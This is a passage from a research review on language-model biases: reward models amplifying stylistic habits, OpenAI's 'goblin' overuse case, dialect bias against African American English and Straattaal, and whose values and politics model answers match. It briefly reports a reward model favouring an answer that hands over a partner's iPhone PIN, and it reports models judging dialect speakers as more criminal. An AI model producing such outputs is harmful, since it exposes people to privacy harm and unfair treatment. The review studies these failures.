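It also assumes that the reward model copies the raters faithfully, but there is evidence that reward models exaggerate some preferences about style. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 comparisons from a widely used set of training data. When only one of the two answers contained jargon, human annotators had chosen it 54.4 per cent of the time, and when only one was a list, 65.5 per cent. The researchers then had people and reward models trained on this data judge pairs of answers that differed mainly in one such feature. The reward models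 disagreed with the majority of people on more than half of the jargon pairs, but on only about 15 per cent of the list pairs, since people liked lists too. Across the study's five features, answers with more of a feature tended to get slightly less approval from people (an average correlation of −0.12) and noticeably more from a strong reward model (0.36).

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how training led the company's models to fill their metaphors with goblins and gremlins. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and by GPT-5.4 the increase was obvious to users. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of the word, so it used the word nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT. OpenAI had trained this personality with a special reward, which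 staff examined by comparing answers to the same tasks with and without the creatures. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets they checked, the reward tended to favour the answers with creatures.

The habit spread beyond the Nerdy personality. During training, mentions of goblins rose by almost the same proportion without the Nerdy instructions as with them. OpenAI had also reused text from its models as examples for supervised fine-tuning, and staff found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. The company withdrew the personality, removed the reward and filtered the data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool, Codex, not to mention the creatures.

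The goblin case is good evidence that rewards can amplify a word and that later training can spread it to unrelated conversations. It doesn't show what raters like, because the preference came from a reward that OpenAI had designed for another purpose. A model can therefore favour a word that isn't the favourite of any group of people.

### Dialect, age or haste

If raters do prefer words like "delve", the most popular explanation is their dialect. In 2024 the journalist Alex Hern suggested in the Guardian that ChatGPT's vocabulary might come from African raters, because "delve" is supposedly more common in African English, particularly in Nigeria. If so, one group's ordinary usage has become the default for everyone, and many people who complain about "delve" are objecting to someone else's standard English.

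The dialect explanation remains unconfirmed. Juzek and Ward (2024) looked for the 21 words in the International Corpus of English, a collection of texts from many English-speaking countries, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because most of the national samples contain only about a million words. In a large collection of mostly news text, "delve" occurs about twice per million words, so a national sample might contain two uses, or none, by chance.

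Their experiments can't settle the matter either, because one recruited participants only in India and the other only in Africa and Southeast Asia. Neither shows whether people there like the words more than people in Britain or the United States do. The participants in India disliked openings with "delve", and the 2025 experiment left the word out. A more direct test would show the same pairs of texts to readers in Lagos, Delhi and London. Models also overuse words for "emphasise" in Finnish and Turkish, but this doesn't rule out a dialect of English as the source. As Juzek suggests, a preference learned from English feedback may carry over to other languages.

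Another possible reason is the raters' age. Raters tend to be young, and almost all of the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Models may therefore have learned a younger generation's vocabulary and accelerated its spread. The participants in the 2025 experiment were 30 years old on average, but without an older group for comparison, the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of age.

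The last explanation is haste. Raters often work under time pressure on unfamiliar subjects, and they may treat a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality because it is quicker to spot than a sound argument. If so, the words would appeal to hurried readers anywhere, and the preference would come more from the working conditions than from the raters themselves. This is plausible because many participants failed the attention checks, which suggests that many people paid to compare texts don't read them closely. Haste is also the easiest of the three explanations to test, by giving some readers less time than others. None of the three has direct support yet, and more than one could be true.

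### What newer models overuse

Lists of a chatbot's favourite words go out of date quickly. When Juzek and Ward repeated their 2024 test with GPT-4o mini, "delves" had fallen from 183 to 23 uses per million words, but "underscores" had risen from 60 to 1,049. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had successive GPT models edit human writing such as abstracts, emails and student essays. Early versions inserted "delve" far more than almost any other word. GPT-5 removes it, so the edited texts use it less than the originals. The researchers attribute this change to OpenAI reacting to the publicity, but raters who had come to dislike the word could have had the same effect without any decision by the company.

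In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) tested 11 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek, Google and Anthropic on 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT. The newer models had stopped using "delve" and "intricate", but several favoured "via" and "beyond" when asked for titles. Most of the models overused "furthermore" when they revised abstracts, but the small GPT-5 nano did not. Models from different companies share many, but not all, of their habits. In Juzek's English data, GPT-4.1 mini's ranking of overused words correlated more strongly with that of Anthropic's Claude Haiku (0.85) than with that of Google's Gemini (0.46).

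Formatting can change even faster. *Feedback Forensics* (2025) compares OpenAI's chat models with GPT-4o on a scale where zero means no difference. GPT-5 used much more bold and italic text than GPT-4o (0.69), while GPT-5.1 (−0.50) and GPT-5.3 (−0.43) used less. Their answers were also much less wordy than GPT-5's. Tuning doesn't always increase such habits. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 0.49 em dashes per thousand words and the tuned version none, while an OpenAI model produced 14. The base figure rests on only four dashes, and OpenAI's base model wasn't available, but the results suggest that companies' tuning can push the same habit in opposite directions.

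Some habits are whole sentence patterns, and the best known is "it's not X, it's Y". *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) attributes this pattern to advertising copy and motivational posts in training text and, above all, to preference learning, though its argument for preference learning is mostly an analogy with words like "delve". Peng and colleagues have more direct evidence about the Mandarin equivalent. They gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to recent models from five companies, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The models used the pattern 2.5 to 9.2 times as densely as people did, although the human texts were responses to different prompts.

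The pattern is sometimes useful, so counting it can't show whether a particular use is a fault. Telling someone that the bottleneck is the disk and not the processor is helpful if they have just replaced the processor. Peng and colleagues therefore checked whether anything in the context of each use had raised the rejected idea, and whether rejecting it told the reader anything new. By this test, 52.8 per cent of 307 uses by models were correct but unnecessary, against 33.3 per cent of 33 uses by people. One model wrote that Lionel Messi's World Cup title was not because he had finally won, but because he had traded more than twenty years for it, though nobody had suggested that the title was only about winning. A chatbot acting as judge called the sentence "slightly odd logically" but still preferred it to a reordered version because it read "smoothly and passionately". According to the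 haste explanation, human raters are also swayed by fluency.

The pattern also seems to become more common during both main stages of tuning. Peng and colleagues found it more often after supervised fine-tuning than in the base model in all five families of open models they studied. In the two families with a separate version trained further by preference learning, it was more common still. In those two families' preference data, answers marked as better were 15 and 27 per cent more likely to contain the pattern than answers marked as worse. Even so, ten of the twelve open models used it at about half the human rate or less, so a habit can grow during tuning without becoming overuse. The researchers compared finished models and retrained none, so they can't say how much of the increase each stage caused.

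## How models treat non-standard dialects

People who write in a non-standard dialect may get less accurate answers from a language model than people who ask the same thing in the standard variety. The model may also reply in standard English, or rewrite their sentences in it, when they would have preferred their own dialect. A model used to screen job applicants may rate some of them lower because of the dialect they write in. A model can have one of these problems without the others, so each needs a separate test.

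Most of the research concerns African American English, a dialect with more than 30 million speakers and consistent grammatical rules. In "he be working", for example, "be" indicates that he works regularly.

### Matching texts by meaning

People who write in different dialects tend to write about different things, so a model may treat them differently because of their topics. Researchers can rule this out by giving the model two versions of a text with the same meaning, such as "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". If the model rates the writer of the first version as less intelligent, the dialect must be responsible, provided the translation is faithful.

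The most widely used collection of paired dialect and standard texts contains 2,019 tweets in African American English, which paid online workers rewrote in standard English. For ReDial, a set of about 1,200 reasoning problems, speakers of African American English rewrote standard English questions in their dialect. Other collections use software that applies grammatical rules, which is cheap but can produce sentences nobody would write.

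*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) checked whether dialect tweets and their standard versions share a meaning by scoring their similarity with an embedding model, where 1 is the maximum. The pairs averaged 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts and 0.53 to 0.87 for translations into six other languages. An embedding model could miss a nuance, such as the use of "be" to show that something happens regularly, but the two versions are clearly about the same thing.

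Matching also removes differences between real users. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) instead added a test question, such as whether a symptom called for a doctor, to the end of each of 8,011 real chatbot conversations. Llama 3 answered Black and white users significantly differently on slightly under half of the medical questions. The researchers deliberately chose medical questions on which the model was uncertain. Using real conversations makes the result realistic, but the conversations differed in topic as well as wording, so the result can't show that dialect was the cause.

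### Less accurate answers

A model's tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, has single tokens mainly for common spellings, so "building" may be one token and "buildin'" three. Across seven tokenisers, Yang found that African American English needed about seven more tokens per hundred words than standard English. This makes the same message slightly more expensive where companies charge by the token. Indian and Singaporean English, however, needed fewer tokens than standard American English.

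The loss of accuracy is more serious. Yang tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, on the ReDial problems, which cover mathematics, logic, programming and planning. The table shows some of the results when the models reasoned step by step.

| Model | Correct in standard English (%) | Correct in African American English (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 91.1 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5.5 mini | 90.1 | 86.7 |
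| Qwen 3 8B | 81.1 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.7 | 69.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66.7 | 65.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.9 | 50.2 |

All eight models did worse in African American English, with or without step-by-step reasoning. For GPT-5.5, the gap was three percentage points, which means it made about a third more mistakes.

*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports that models answered only 87 to 94 per cent of the questions in one general-knowledge test correctly in Appalachian English. Those figures cover only questions that each model had already answered correctly in standard English, so the score could only fall from 100 per cent, and any rewording might make a model miss a few. Yang's comparison is more convincing because it includes other alterations. African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while scrambling some of the letters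 or translating the questions into another language lowered it by at most 1.2 points.

The tokeniser could cause the accuracy gap between dialects if it breaks unfamiliar spellings into pieces that the model handles poorly. To test this, Yang made nine smaller models read every text one character at a time, so that both dialects were split the same way. The gap widened in five models and narrowed in four, so the way a model divides words when it reads a question can't be the whole cause. Tokenisation during training may still contribute, since these models had learned from ordinary tokens.

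Training data is another likely cause. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of the documents in major datasets, partly because quality filters remove so much of it. Yang found that nine base models gave each token of African American English, on average, a little over half the probability they gave to tokens in the standard version.

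Yang also compared gradients. A text's gradient is the list of adjustments to a model's internal numbers that would make it predict that text better. The gradients of the standard and dialect versions of the same problem had an average similarity of 0.35, lower than the 0.57 for unrelated problems in standard English. If only meaning mattered, the two versions would have nearly the same gradients. Deleting 15 per cent of the characters from a standard text had about the same effect (0.36) as changing its dialect.

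Yang concludes that dialect versions are harder for models to learn from than unrelated standard texts. The gradients are weaker evidence for this than they seem, because unfamiliar grammar should produce different adjustments, and a model needs them to learn "he be working". Yang also trained no models, so the study could find differences at every stage but could not show which ones cause the wrong answers.

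### What reward models favour

Preference learning might correct this disadvantage or add to it, depending on how reward models score the two dialects. The findings of two studies appear to conflict on this.

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 comparisons, using software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English. All 17 were worse at picking the answer marked as better in the original data when the text was translated, by four percentage points on average. For example, one reward model correctly favoured a refusal when a user asked in standard English for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured an answer that supplied a PIN when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The reward models also gave lower scores to answers in African American English, even when the prompt was in that dialect.

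In Yang's study of ten reward models, the favoured dialect varied by task and by model. The models tended to score standard English higher on programming problems and African American English higher on logic and planning. One model built on a base version of Llama favoured standard English, while another that the same developer built on the tuned version favoured African American English.

The main explanation is probably that the studies measured different things. Mire and colleagues held the prompt fixed and changed the dialect of the answer. Yang held the answer fixed and changed the dialect of the question, calculating

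r(question in standard English, answer) − r(question in African American English, answer).

Scores are only meaningful for comparing answers to the same prompt, so a difference in scores between two users' prompts can be arbitrary. This may be why Yang's results change direction so easily. Such a difference wouldn't by itself make a tuned model answer either user differently. The difference that Mire and colleagues measured would, because it concerns which reply to a given user scores higher.

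Their result has its own weakness, which is that it relies on translation software. Linguistics students who spoke African American English rated one part of the software on social media posts and gave its output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. Reward models may have scored the translated answers lower because they sounded odd, not because they were in dialect. When Mire and colleagues used human-written pairs, mostly tweets, six reward models favoured standard English and nine favoured African American English. But those texts had no prompts and looked little like a chatbot's answers, so this isn't a fair test either. In a better test, speakers of the dialect would write both versions of a chatbot's reply.

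Yang also used Christian and colleagues' method of scoring single tokens as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The two groups of tokens don't match in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer in any dialect.

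### Replies that steer users towards the standard

Finished models reply in standard English by default. Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, wrote 287 requests in standard American English and six other varieties of English. They measured how much a model adapts by dividing the difference between its replies by the difference between the requests. A ratio of 0 means the model answers everyone in the same variety, and 1 means its replies differ as much as the requests do. They excluded words that a reply copied from the request.

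In OLMo 2 7B, an open model, the ratio for British spelling fell from 0.17 in the base model to 0.12 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.06 after preference learning. For African American English, it was 0.02 in the base model and fell to almost nothing after supervised fine-tuning. The tuned model could still produce the dialect when asked, using the counted features at 57 per cent of their rate in authentic text, compared with 1 per cent when not asked. Among five commercial chatbots, the ratio never exceeded 0.01 for African American English but was between 0.12 and 0.50 for Nigerian Pidgin, so these chatbots don't answer every stigmatised variety in standard English.

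Kou and colleagues also looked for unequal treatment that such uniform replies could hide. They measured how much preference learning changed the probability of a reply that matched the user's variety, compared with a standard reply with the same content. After adjusting for how probable each reply was beforehand, they found that preference learning favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish (colloquial Singaporean English) in all ten model families. This is what standard language ideology would predict. However, the researchers chose this analysis after seeing some of the data, and their planned analysis gave a clear result in only two families. Changing "color" to "colour" is also a smaller departure from standard American English than changing a verb form, so prestige may not be the only reason for the difference.

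A model that completes or edits a user's text can replace their dialect more directly. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six open models with the opening "But I ain't doing no dishes". Five favoured continuing with "I'm going to stay in my room" over "Imma stay in my room". Across all the tweets in the collection, double negatives such as "ain't nobody" triggered the strongest preference for standard English. The test may exaggerate the effect, because Google's Gemini wrote the standard versions and models may predict another model's prose more easily than a person's.

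The same paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful and wanted to choose when a model uses African American English. Mire and colleagues cite another study, in which speakers of the dialect rated a chatbot that used it as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. These findings are compatible, since a person may not want a model to correct her dialect but may not want the model to use it either.

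Developers who want a model to adapt to a user's dialect also have to stop it from overusing that dialect. Kou and colleagues added training pairs in which the preferred reply was in dialect, but this affected dialect features outside those pairs only when the pairs made up a third of the data. The model then began using dialect with people who had written in standard English, and some of its Singlish replies contained over nine times as many dialect features as the user's request. Training on pairs that also penalised exaggeration and unwanted dialect kept dialect out of replies to standard English users, at least in a small model.

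### Judgments of speakers

The best-known evidence that models judge people by their dialect comes from Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They adapted the matched-guise technique, in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners what the speakers are like. The researchers put a tweet into a sentence such as "A person who says '...' tends to be" and recorded the probability of various adjectives as the next word. An adjective's association with African American English is the average, over many texts, of

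log(P(adjective | African American English text) / P(adjective | standard English text)).

A positive score means the model links the adjective more with the dialect, and a score of 0.7 means the adjective is about twice as probable after a dialect text.

Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The adjectives that GPT-4 linked most strongly with African American English were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked about African Americans explicitly, its top adjectives were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". They call the stereotypes linked to the dialect covert, because the prompt never mentions race. They found these stereotypes more negative than any that Americans had expressed in a series of surveys going back to 1933. The comparison is uneven because the surveys asked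 people about African Americans openly.

The models also matched African American English with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard, and standard English with psychologist, professor and economist. An earlier version of the paper, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), describes imaginary trials in which a text by the defendant was the only evidence. The models convicted 68.7 per cent of defendants who used African American English and 62.1 per cent of those who used standard English. In murder cases, they chose the death penalty over life imprisonment for 27.7 per cent of the first group and 22.8 per cent of the second. These figures combine texts that had the same meaning in both dialects with texts that did not, but the researchers report similar results for both kinds. No court decides a case this way, so the experiment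 provides evidence of prejudice but does not estimate its effect on real trials.

Further tests with Appalachian English and with text full of errors indicated that a general bias against unusual text doesn't explain the findings. Training on human feedback didn't remove the prejudice. GPT-3.5, which had such training, described African Americans much more favourably than its predecessor GPT-3 did, but its covert stereotypes were not significantly different.

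More recent models show the same tendency. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate the 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. When the models saw one tweet at a time, all three gave standard English higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. The difference was moderate for articulateness and negligible for determination. When DeepSeek-V3 saw both versions together, the differences in its scores grew by about half on average. This matters because employers usually compare applicants with one another. However, the models were rating the tweets' content rather than their writers, and other versions of Llama didn't show the same increase.

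Kondapally and colleagues also found that labelling tweets by dialect often made side-by-side ratings more unequal. They present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' finding that models describe African Americans favourably when asked directly. Both results can be right, because labelling a tweet as African American English is different from asking what African Americans are like.

### Straattaal, and what "implicit" means for a model

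Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues (2026) gave people and newer models similar tests in *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal*. Straattaal ("street language") is a way of speaking Dutch that developed in multicultural cities and borrows words from languages such as Sranan, which is spoken in Suriname. "Doekoe", for instance, means money.

The researchers measured the implicit attitudes of 83 Dutch speakers with a sorting task. Participants pressed one of two keys to classify Straattaal words, standard Dutch words, and names such as Mohamed and Thomas. They were faster when Straattaal shared a key with names associated with a migration background, and their average score was 0.99 on a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no association. Participants also rated both varieties on sliders from 0 to 100, which measured their explicit attitudes.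 They placed Straattaal 45 points closer to "with migration background" than they placed standard Dutch, and rated it 44 points more negatively.

Seven models assigned 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents to one of two names. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is completely stereotypical, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.87, GPT-5.1 scored 0.80 and Qwen3-30B scored 0.05. In slider ratings, Claude and GPT-5.1 linked Straattaal with a migration background about as strongly as people did. Straattaal developed among migrants and their children, so this link isn't in itself an unfavourable judgment. Six of the seven models also rated Straattaal at least 40 points lower than standard Dutch on social class, which is closer to an unfavourable judgment.

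Qwen3-30B was the exception, with slider ratings that went against the stereotype on five of the six attributes, including class, ethnicity and overall evaluation. These reversed ratings came mostly from runs in which the researchers had told the models to answer as a Straattaal user. In the other runs Qwen's ratings were close to neutral, so the reversal doesn't mean that it had the opposite prejudice.

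It is also doubtful that the word task measures anything implicit. The human test relies on reaction times, but the models stated which name went with each word. When Oldenhof and colleagues gave 40 other people the models' version, participants sorted every word according to the stereotype in 100 of 160 attempts, which suggests that they noticed the categories and sorted deliberately. People's implicit and explicit scores were only weakly correlated (0.19), while the models' scores on the two tasks were more strongly correlated (0.58 even when the prompt didn't name the categories). The researchers suggest that both tasks may draw on the same learned associations in a model, whereas in people they draw on partly separate processes.

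## Whose values model answers match

For decades, pollsters have asked people about religion, immigration and women's rights. To find out whose values a model encodes, researchers can ask it the same questions and see whose answers its own most closely match. Most of the evidence comes from this method, and the results depend on details that are easy to overlook.

### From survey answers to a score

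Respondents to the European Social Survey rate how much they agree that gay and lesbian couples should have the same rights to adopt children as straight couples, from 1 ("agree strongly") to 5 ("disagree strongly"). To compare a model with them, a researcher gives it the same question and options without mentioning any country or group. With some models, she can see the probability of each option and treat these probabilities as a spread of opinion. With others, she asks many times and takes the most common answer. She then measures how far the model's answer is from the answers of each person or group in the survey, and averages the results across all the questions into an alignment score. The score measures how similar the answers are, not whether they are right, so a high score for Swedes means that the model answers the survey much as Swedes do.

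*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus et al., 2023) compared nine models with 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 poll questions. Models trained on human feedback were closer to liberal, educated and wealthy people than base models were, and all nine were a poor match for Mormons, widowed people and people over 65. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen et al., 2023) asked an Anthropic model 2,556 questions from international surveys. Its answers were closest to opinion in the United States, Canada, Australia and parts of Europe and South America, and asking in Russian didn't bring them closer to Russian opinion. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg et al., 2023) compared three GPT models with 107 countries. All three leaned towards personal freedom and tolerance,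 but they varied in how secular they were.

A newer model can match one group better than another and still match both worse than its predecessor did. On Santurkar and colleagues' scale, where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.774 for liberals and 0.773 for conservatives, while the later, tuned text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 and 0.683. One reason for the lower scores is that text-davinci-003's answers to a given question hardly varied. For example, its approval rating for President Biden was over 99 per cent, a level not found in any large group of Americans.

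A country can also appear well matched just because its values are close to the world average. Sukiennik, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM*, told ten models to answer as an average person from each of 20 countries. The answers clustered near a world average whatever the country, so India, which is close to that average, appeared to be the best matched. To correct for this, they divided each country's distance from the world average by the models' error for that country. A model that always gave the world average would score 1 for every country. The United States scored 1.99, but 15 of the 20 countries scored below 1, meaning that the models' answers for them were less accurate than the world average would have been. China was one of the 15, at 0.87, although half of the models were Chinese.

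### Education, income, religion and country

Most of these studies compare models with whole countries. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, also compared them with social groups across countries. They used the European Social Survey of 2023–24, which covers 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel, and selected 47 questions on subjects such as trust, climate change, gender equality and personal values. They asked ten commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek each question 20 times in English, and took each model's most common answer. Two of the ten were the same Mistral model at different reasoning settings. They left out eight items that at least one model had refused every time.

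The score for one person, one model and one question is

1 − |person's answer − model's answer| / number of options.

If a person answers 2 on a five-point scale and the model answers 1, the score is 0.8. Answers at opposite extremes still score 0.2, because the largest distance is four steps and the formula divides by five. A score of 0.6 is therefore the midpoint of the possible range.

Average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7, but they are a poor way to rank models. A model that always chose the middle of a five-point scale would never be more than two steps from anyone's answer, so it could not score below 0.6. Claude Opus 4.7 does tend to choose middle answers. Comparing how well the same model matches different groups is more informative, and the results of that comparison were mostly similar across the ten models. The table shows some of the gaps between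 groups, averaged over all ten models. The last column converts them into steps on a five-point scale, where one step is worth 0.2.

| Better matched | Worse matched | Gap in score | Gap in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 | 0.45 |
| Protestants | Muslims | 0.051 | 0.26 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People finding it hardest to manage | 0.039 | 0.19 |
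| Women | Men | 0.010 | 0.05 |

These gaps are small for any single question but consistent. Scores rose with education, with a noticeable jump between master's degrees and doctorates. They also rose with income and were higher for people in white-collar occupations and people who had grown up without money troubles. Scores were below average for unemployed people and for people who didn't feel part of their country's ethnic majority. *Implicit bias in digital health* reports that models also represent the public health attitudes of educated and well-paid people around the world more faithfully.

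Religious people generally scored lower than non-religious people, and Muslims scored lowest of all the social groups, 0.035 below average. Several questions concern same-sex couples and the treatment of women, and on these the models either supported equal rights or refused to answer. Wightman and colleagues suggest that these questions may account for much of the religious gap and the small gap between men and women. If so, the result reflects traditional views on sex and gender more than religion as a whole, and a survey with more questions on charity or family duty might rank the groups differently.

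Model answers matched people living on farms or in the countryside better than people in any other type of place. They also matched people who spend little or no time on the internet better than average, as they did the heaviest users. *Implicit bias in digital health*, however, found that models represent internet users better. The two studies asked about different subjects in different parts of the world, which may explain the conflict.

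In all of these comparisons, a low score can reflect division within a group instead of distance from the model. Suppose half of a group strongly agrees that gay couples should be able to adopt (1) and the other half strongly disagrees (5). If the model answers 1, half of the group scores 1 and the other half 0.2, which averages 0.6. If it answers 3, everyone scores 0.6. Every other answer gives the same average. In a second group, everyone answers 3. The model scores 1 if it also answers 3, and its score falls to 0.6 only if it answers 1 or 5. The divided group's score is therefore always equal to the lowest score possible for the united group.

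Santurkar and colleagues' measure partly avoids this because it compares the full distribution of a model's answers with the group's. A model that answered 1 half the time and 5 the other half would match the divided group perfectly, but a model that always gives the same answer still couldn't match it.

As a related check, Wightman and colleagues calculated the scores of an imaginary model that always chooses the middle option. These scores depend only on how extreme people's answers are. They differed between groups, but not in a way that could explain the main results. Extreme or divided answers may still account for part of the gap for some groups, particularly with models that tend to choose the middle option.

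Bulgarians might also score lower than Swedes only because fewer of them are rich, highly educated or Protestant. To test this, the researchers gave more weight to people who were unusual for their country, so that every country had roughly the same social mix. The differences between countries shrank only slightly. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell from 0.0315 to 0.0294. The reweighting balanced religion least well, so religion may explain a little more of the difference than this result suggests.

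A person's country and 15 social variables together explained between 28 per cent (DeepSeek V4) and 43 per cent (Claude Opus 4.7) of the variation in individual scores. Country alone explained 7 per cent for Mistral Large, 28 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6 and between 15 and 22 per cent for the other models. That was about as much as the 15 social variables explained together, or more. The figures don't show how much education or income contributes alone, and the two overlap. More than half of the variation remained unexplained for every model, so people with the same country, religion, income and education still differ widely in how well a model matches them.

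Country mattered less when the researchers used only the 21 questions about personal values, each of which describes a person, such as someone who wants to be rich, and asks how similar the respondent is. On these questions, social variables explained much more than country did for most of the models, including those from OpenAI and DeepSeek. Nationality may therefore matter more for opinions on public issues than for what people want from their own lives.

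### Replies to everyday requests

Zhang and colleagues studied 60 ordinary requests rather than questionnaires, which few people ask a chatbot to fill in. The requests included what electronics to buy for a five-year-old niece and how to toast a groom one used to date. Most of the requests tested one of two dimensions of values. The first runs from traditional values (religion, family ties and respect for authority) to secular ones, and the second from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values such as personal autonomy and tolerance.

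For each request, the researchers prepared a reply from each end of a dimension, a balanced reply, and the ordinary reply of Meta's Llama 3.3. They surveyed 15,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose their favourite reply to each of 20 requests and received a score between 0 and 1 on each dimension. To put 21 models on the same scale, the researchers had GPT-4o compare each model's own reply with the balanced one. GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels 80 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the language and the dimension.

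In English, nearly all of the models' replies were secular and self-expressive on average. Zhang and colleagues calculated that they matched 41 per cent of human preferences, meaning that 41 per cent of people were at least as secular as the least secular model result and at least as self-expressive as the least self-expressive one. The figure isn't the share of people who liked the models' replies.

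The human scores also leave out every choice of Llama's ordinary reply. Americans chose that reply 61 per cent of the time, Italians 53, the French 51, Brazilians 45 and Indians 35. Adding these choices back moves people's scores towards self-expression, partly because Llama's reply usually leaned that way, which gave people two self-expressive options and only one about survival. But people who choose one of four replies more than half the time evidently like something about it, though that may be its style rather than its values. The survey is strong evidence that people differ more than models do, but much weaker evidence that the other 59 per cent are unhappy with the replies they get.

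The values that models express vary with the language. In French, Italian and Portuguese, the models leaned the same way as in English but less strongly, and in Hindi some of them moved towards traditional and survival values. When asked for an introduction to a paper on Wikipedia, a small Llama model wrote about inclusivity and civic engagement in English, and about free access, accuracy and saving time in Hindi.

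People's preferences varied greatly within each country but hardly at all between countries, which seems to conflict with the gap between Sweden and Bulgaria. The results probably differ because national surveys cover God, homosexuality and trust in institutions, while most of these requests concern things like productivity tips, on which people in India and France have less reason to disagree.

### Political leanings

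Dozens of studies have found that chatbots lean left of centre on political questionnaires. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, replicated this finding and then tested whether it holds for real decisions. For the replication, he gave 66 models the Smartvote questionnaire, which Swiss voters use to find candidates who agree with them, and compared the answers with those of 184 members of parliament. All 66 models fell in a narrow centre-left region, and neither the country where a model was made nor whether its weights were public made any difference. The leading models from different developers agreed with one another more than politicians in the same party do (92.3 per cent against 88.6).

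Barmettler then had leading models vote on 48 national referendums held between 2021 and 2026, using summaries from the government's official booklets. Google's Gemini refused almost every time, which left eight models. On the questionnaire, the models' agreement with parties had fallen steadily from left to right, with an average correlation of −0.77, but on the referendums it was highest with parties in the centre. The models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte on the questionnaire, but 22 points less on the referendums.

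Grok and Mistral voted against almost all of the 48 proposals, with Grok voting yes on three and Mistral on eight. Both rejected conservative proposals at least as often as progressive ones. A questionnaire would hardly reveal this tendency to reject change from either side.

Another possible explanation for the referendum findings is that the models recalled how the votes had gone. Barmettler's prompts gave the title and date of each vote, and GPT-5.4's answers matched the winning side in 97.9 per cent of all votes and in 92.3 per cent of the close ones. Centrist parties are often on the winning side in Switzerland, so a model that recalled the results would look centrist. Recall can't explain Grok's answers, which matched only 60.4 per cent of the results. A test on referendums held after a model's training would settle the question.

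*Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2026) studied what models write when Swedish voters ask for help. Before the September 2026 election, the researchers combined 107 policy proposals, such as a tax on flying, with 77 writing tasks, such as an essay or a blog post, and worded each request neutrally, favourably and unfavourably. Six models produced 148,302 texts. Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral took similar positions, while ChatGPT more often stayed neutral or ambivalent. Grok differed most from the others on migration, crime and gender. All six models were closest to the centre-left Social Democrats, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no model significantly closer to one party than to another.

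There is good evidence that models lean left of centre on questionnaires, but little evidence that their answers form a consistent outlook. Ceron and colleagues, cited by Barmettler, found left-leaning answers on the environment and welfare but right-leaning ones on law and order. Santurkar and colleagues found that models with generally liberal answers were conservative on religion. In Barmettler's own data, a model's position on the questionnaire didn't predict which parties it would side with in referendums, though eight models are too few to rule out a link. Many voters also combine opinions from different parties, so an inconsistent model may still resemble an ordinary person, though not a party member. The label "left-wing" is a poor guide to what such a model will write about a particular issue, such as prison sentences.

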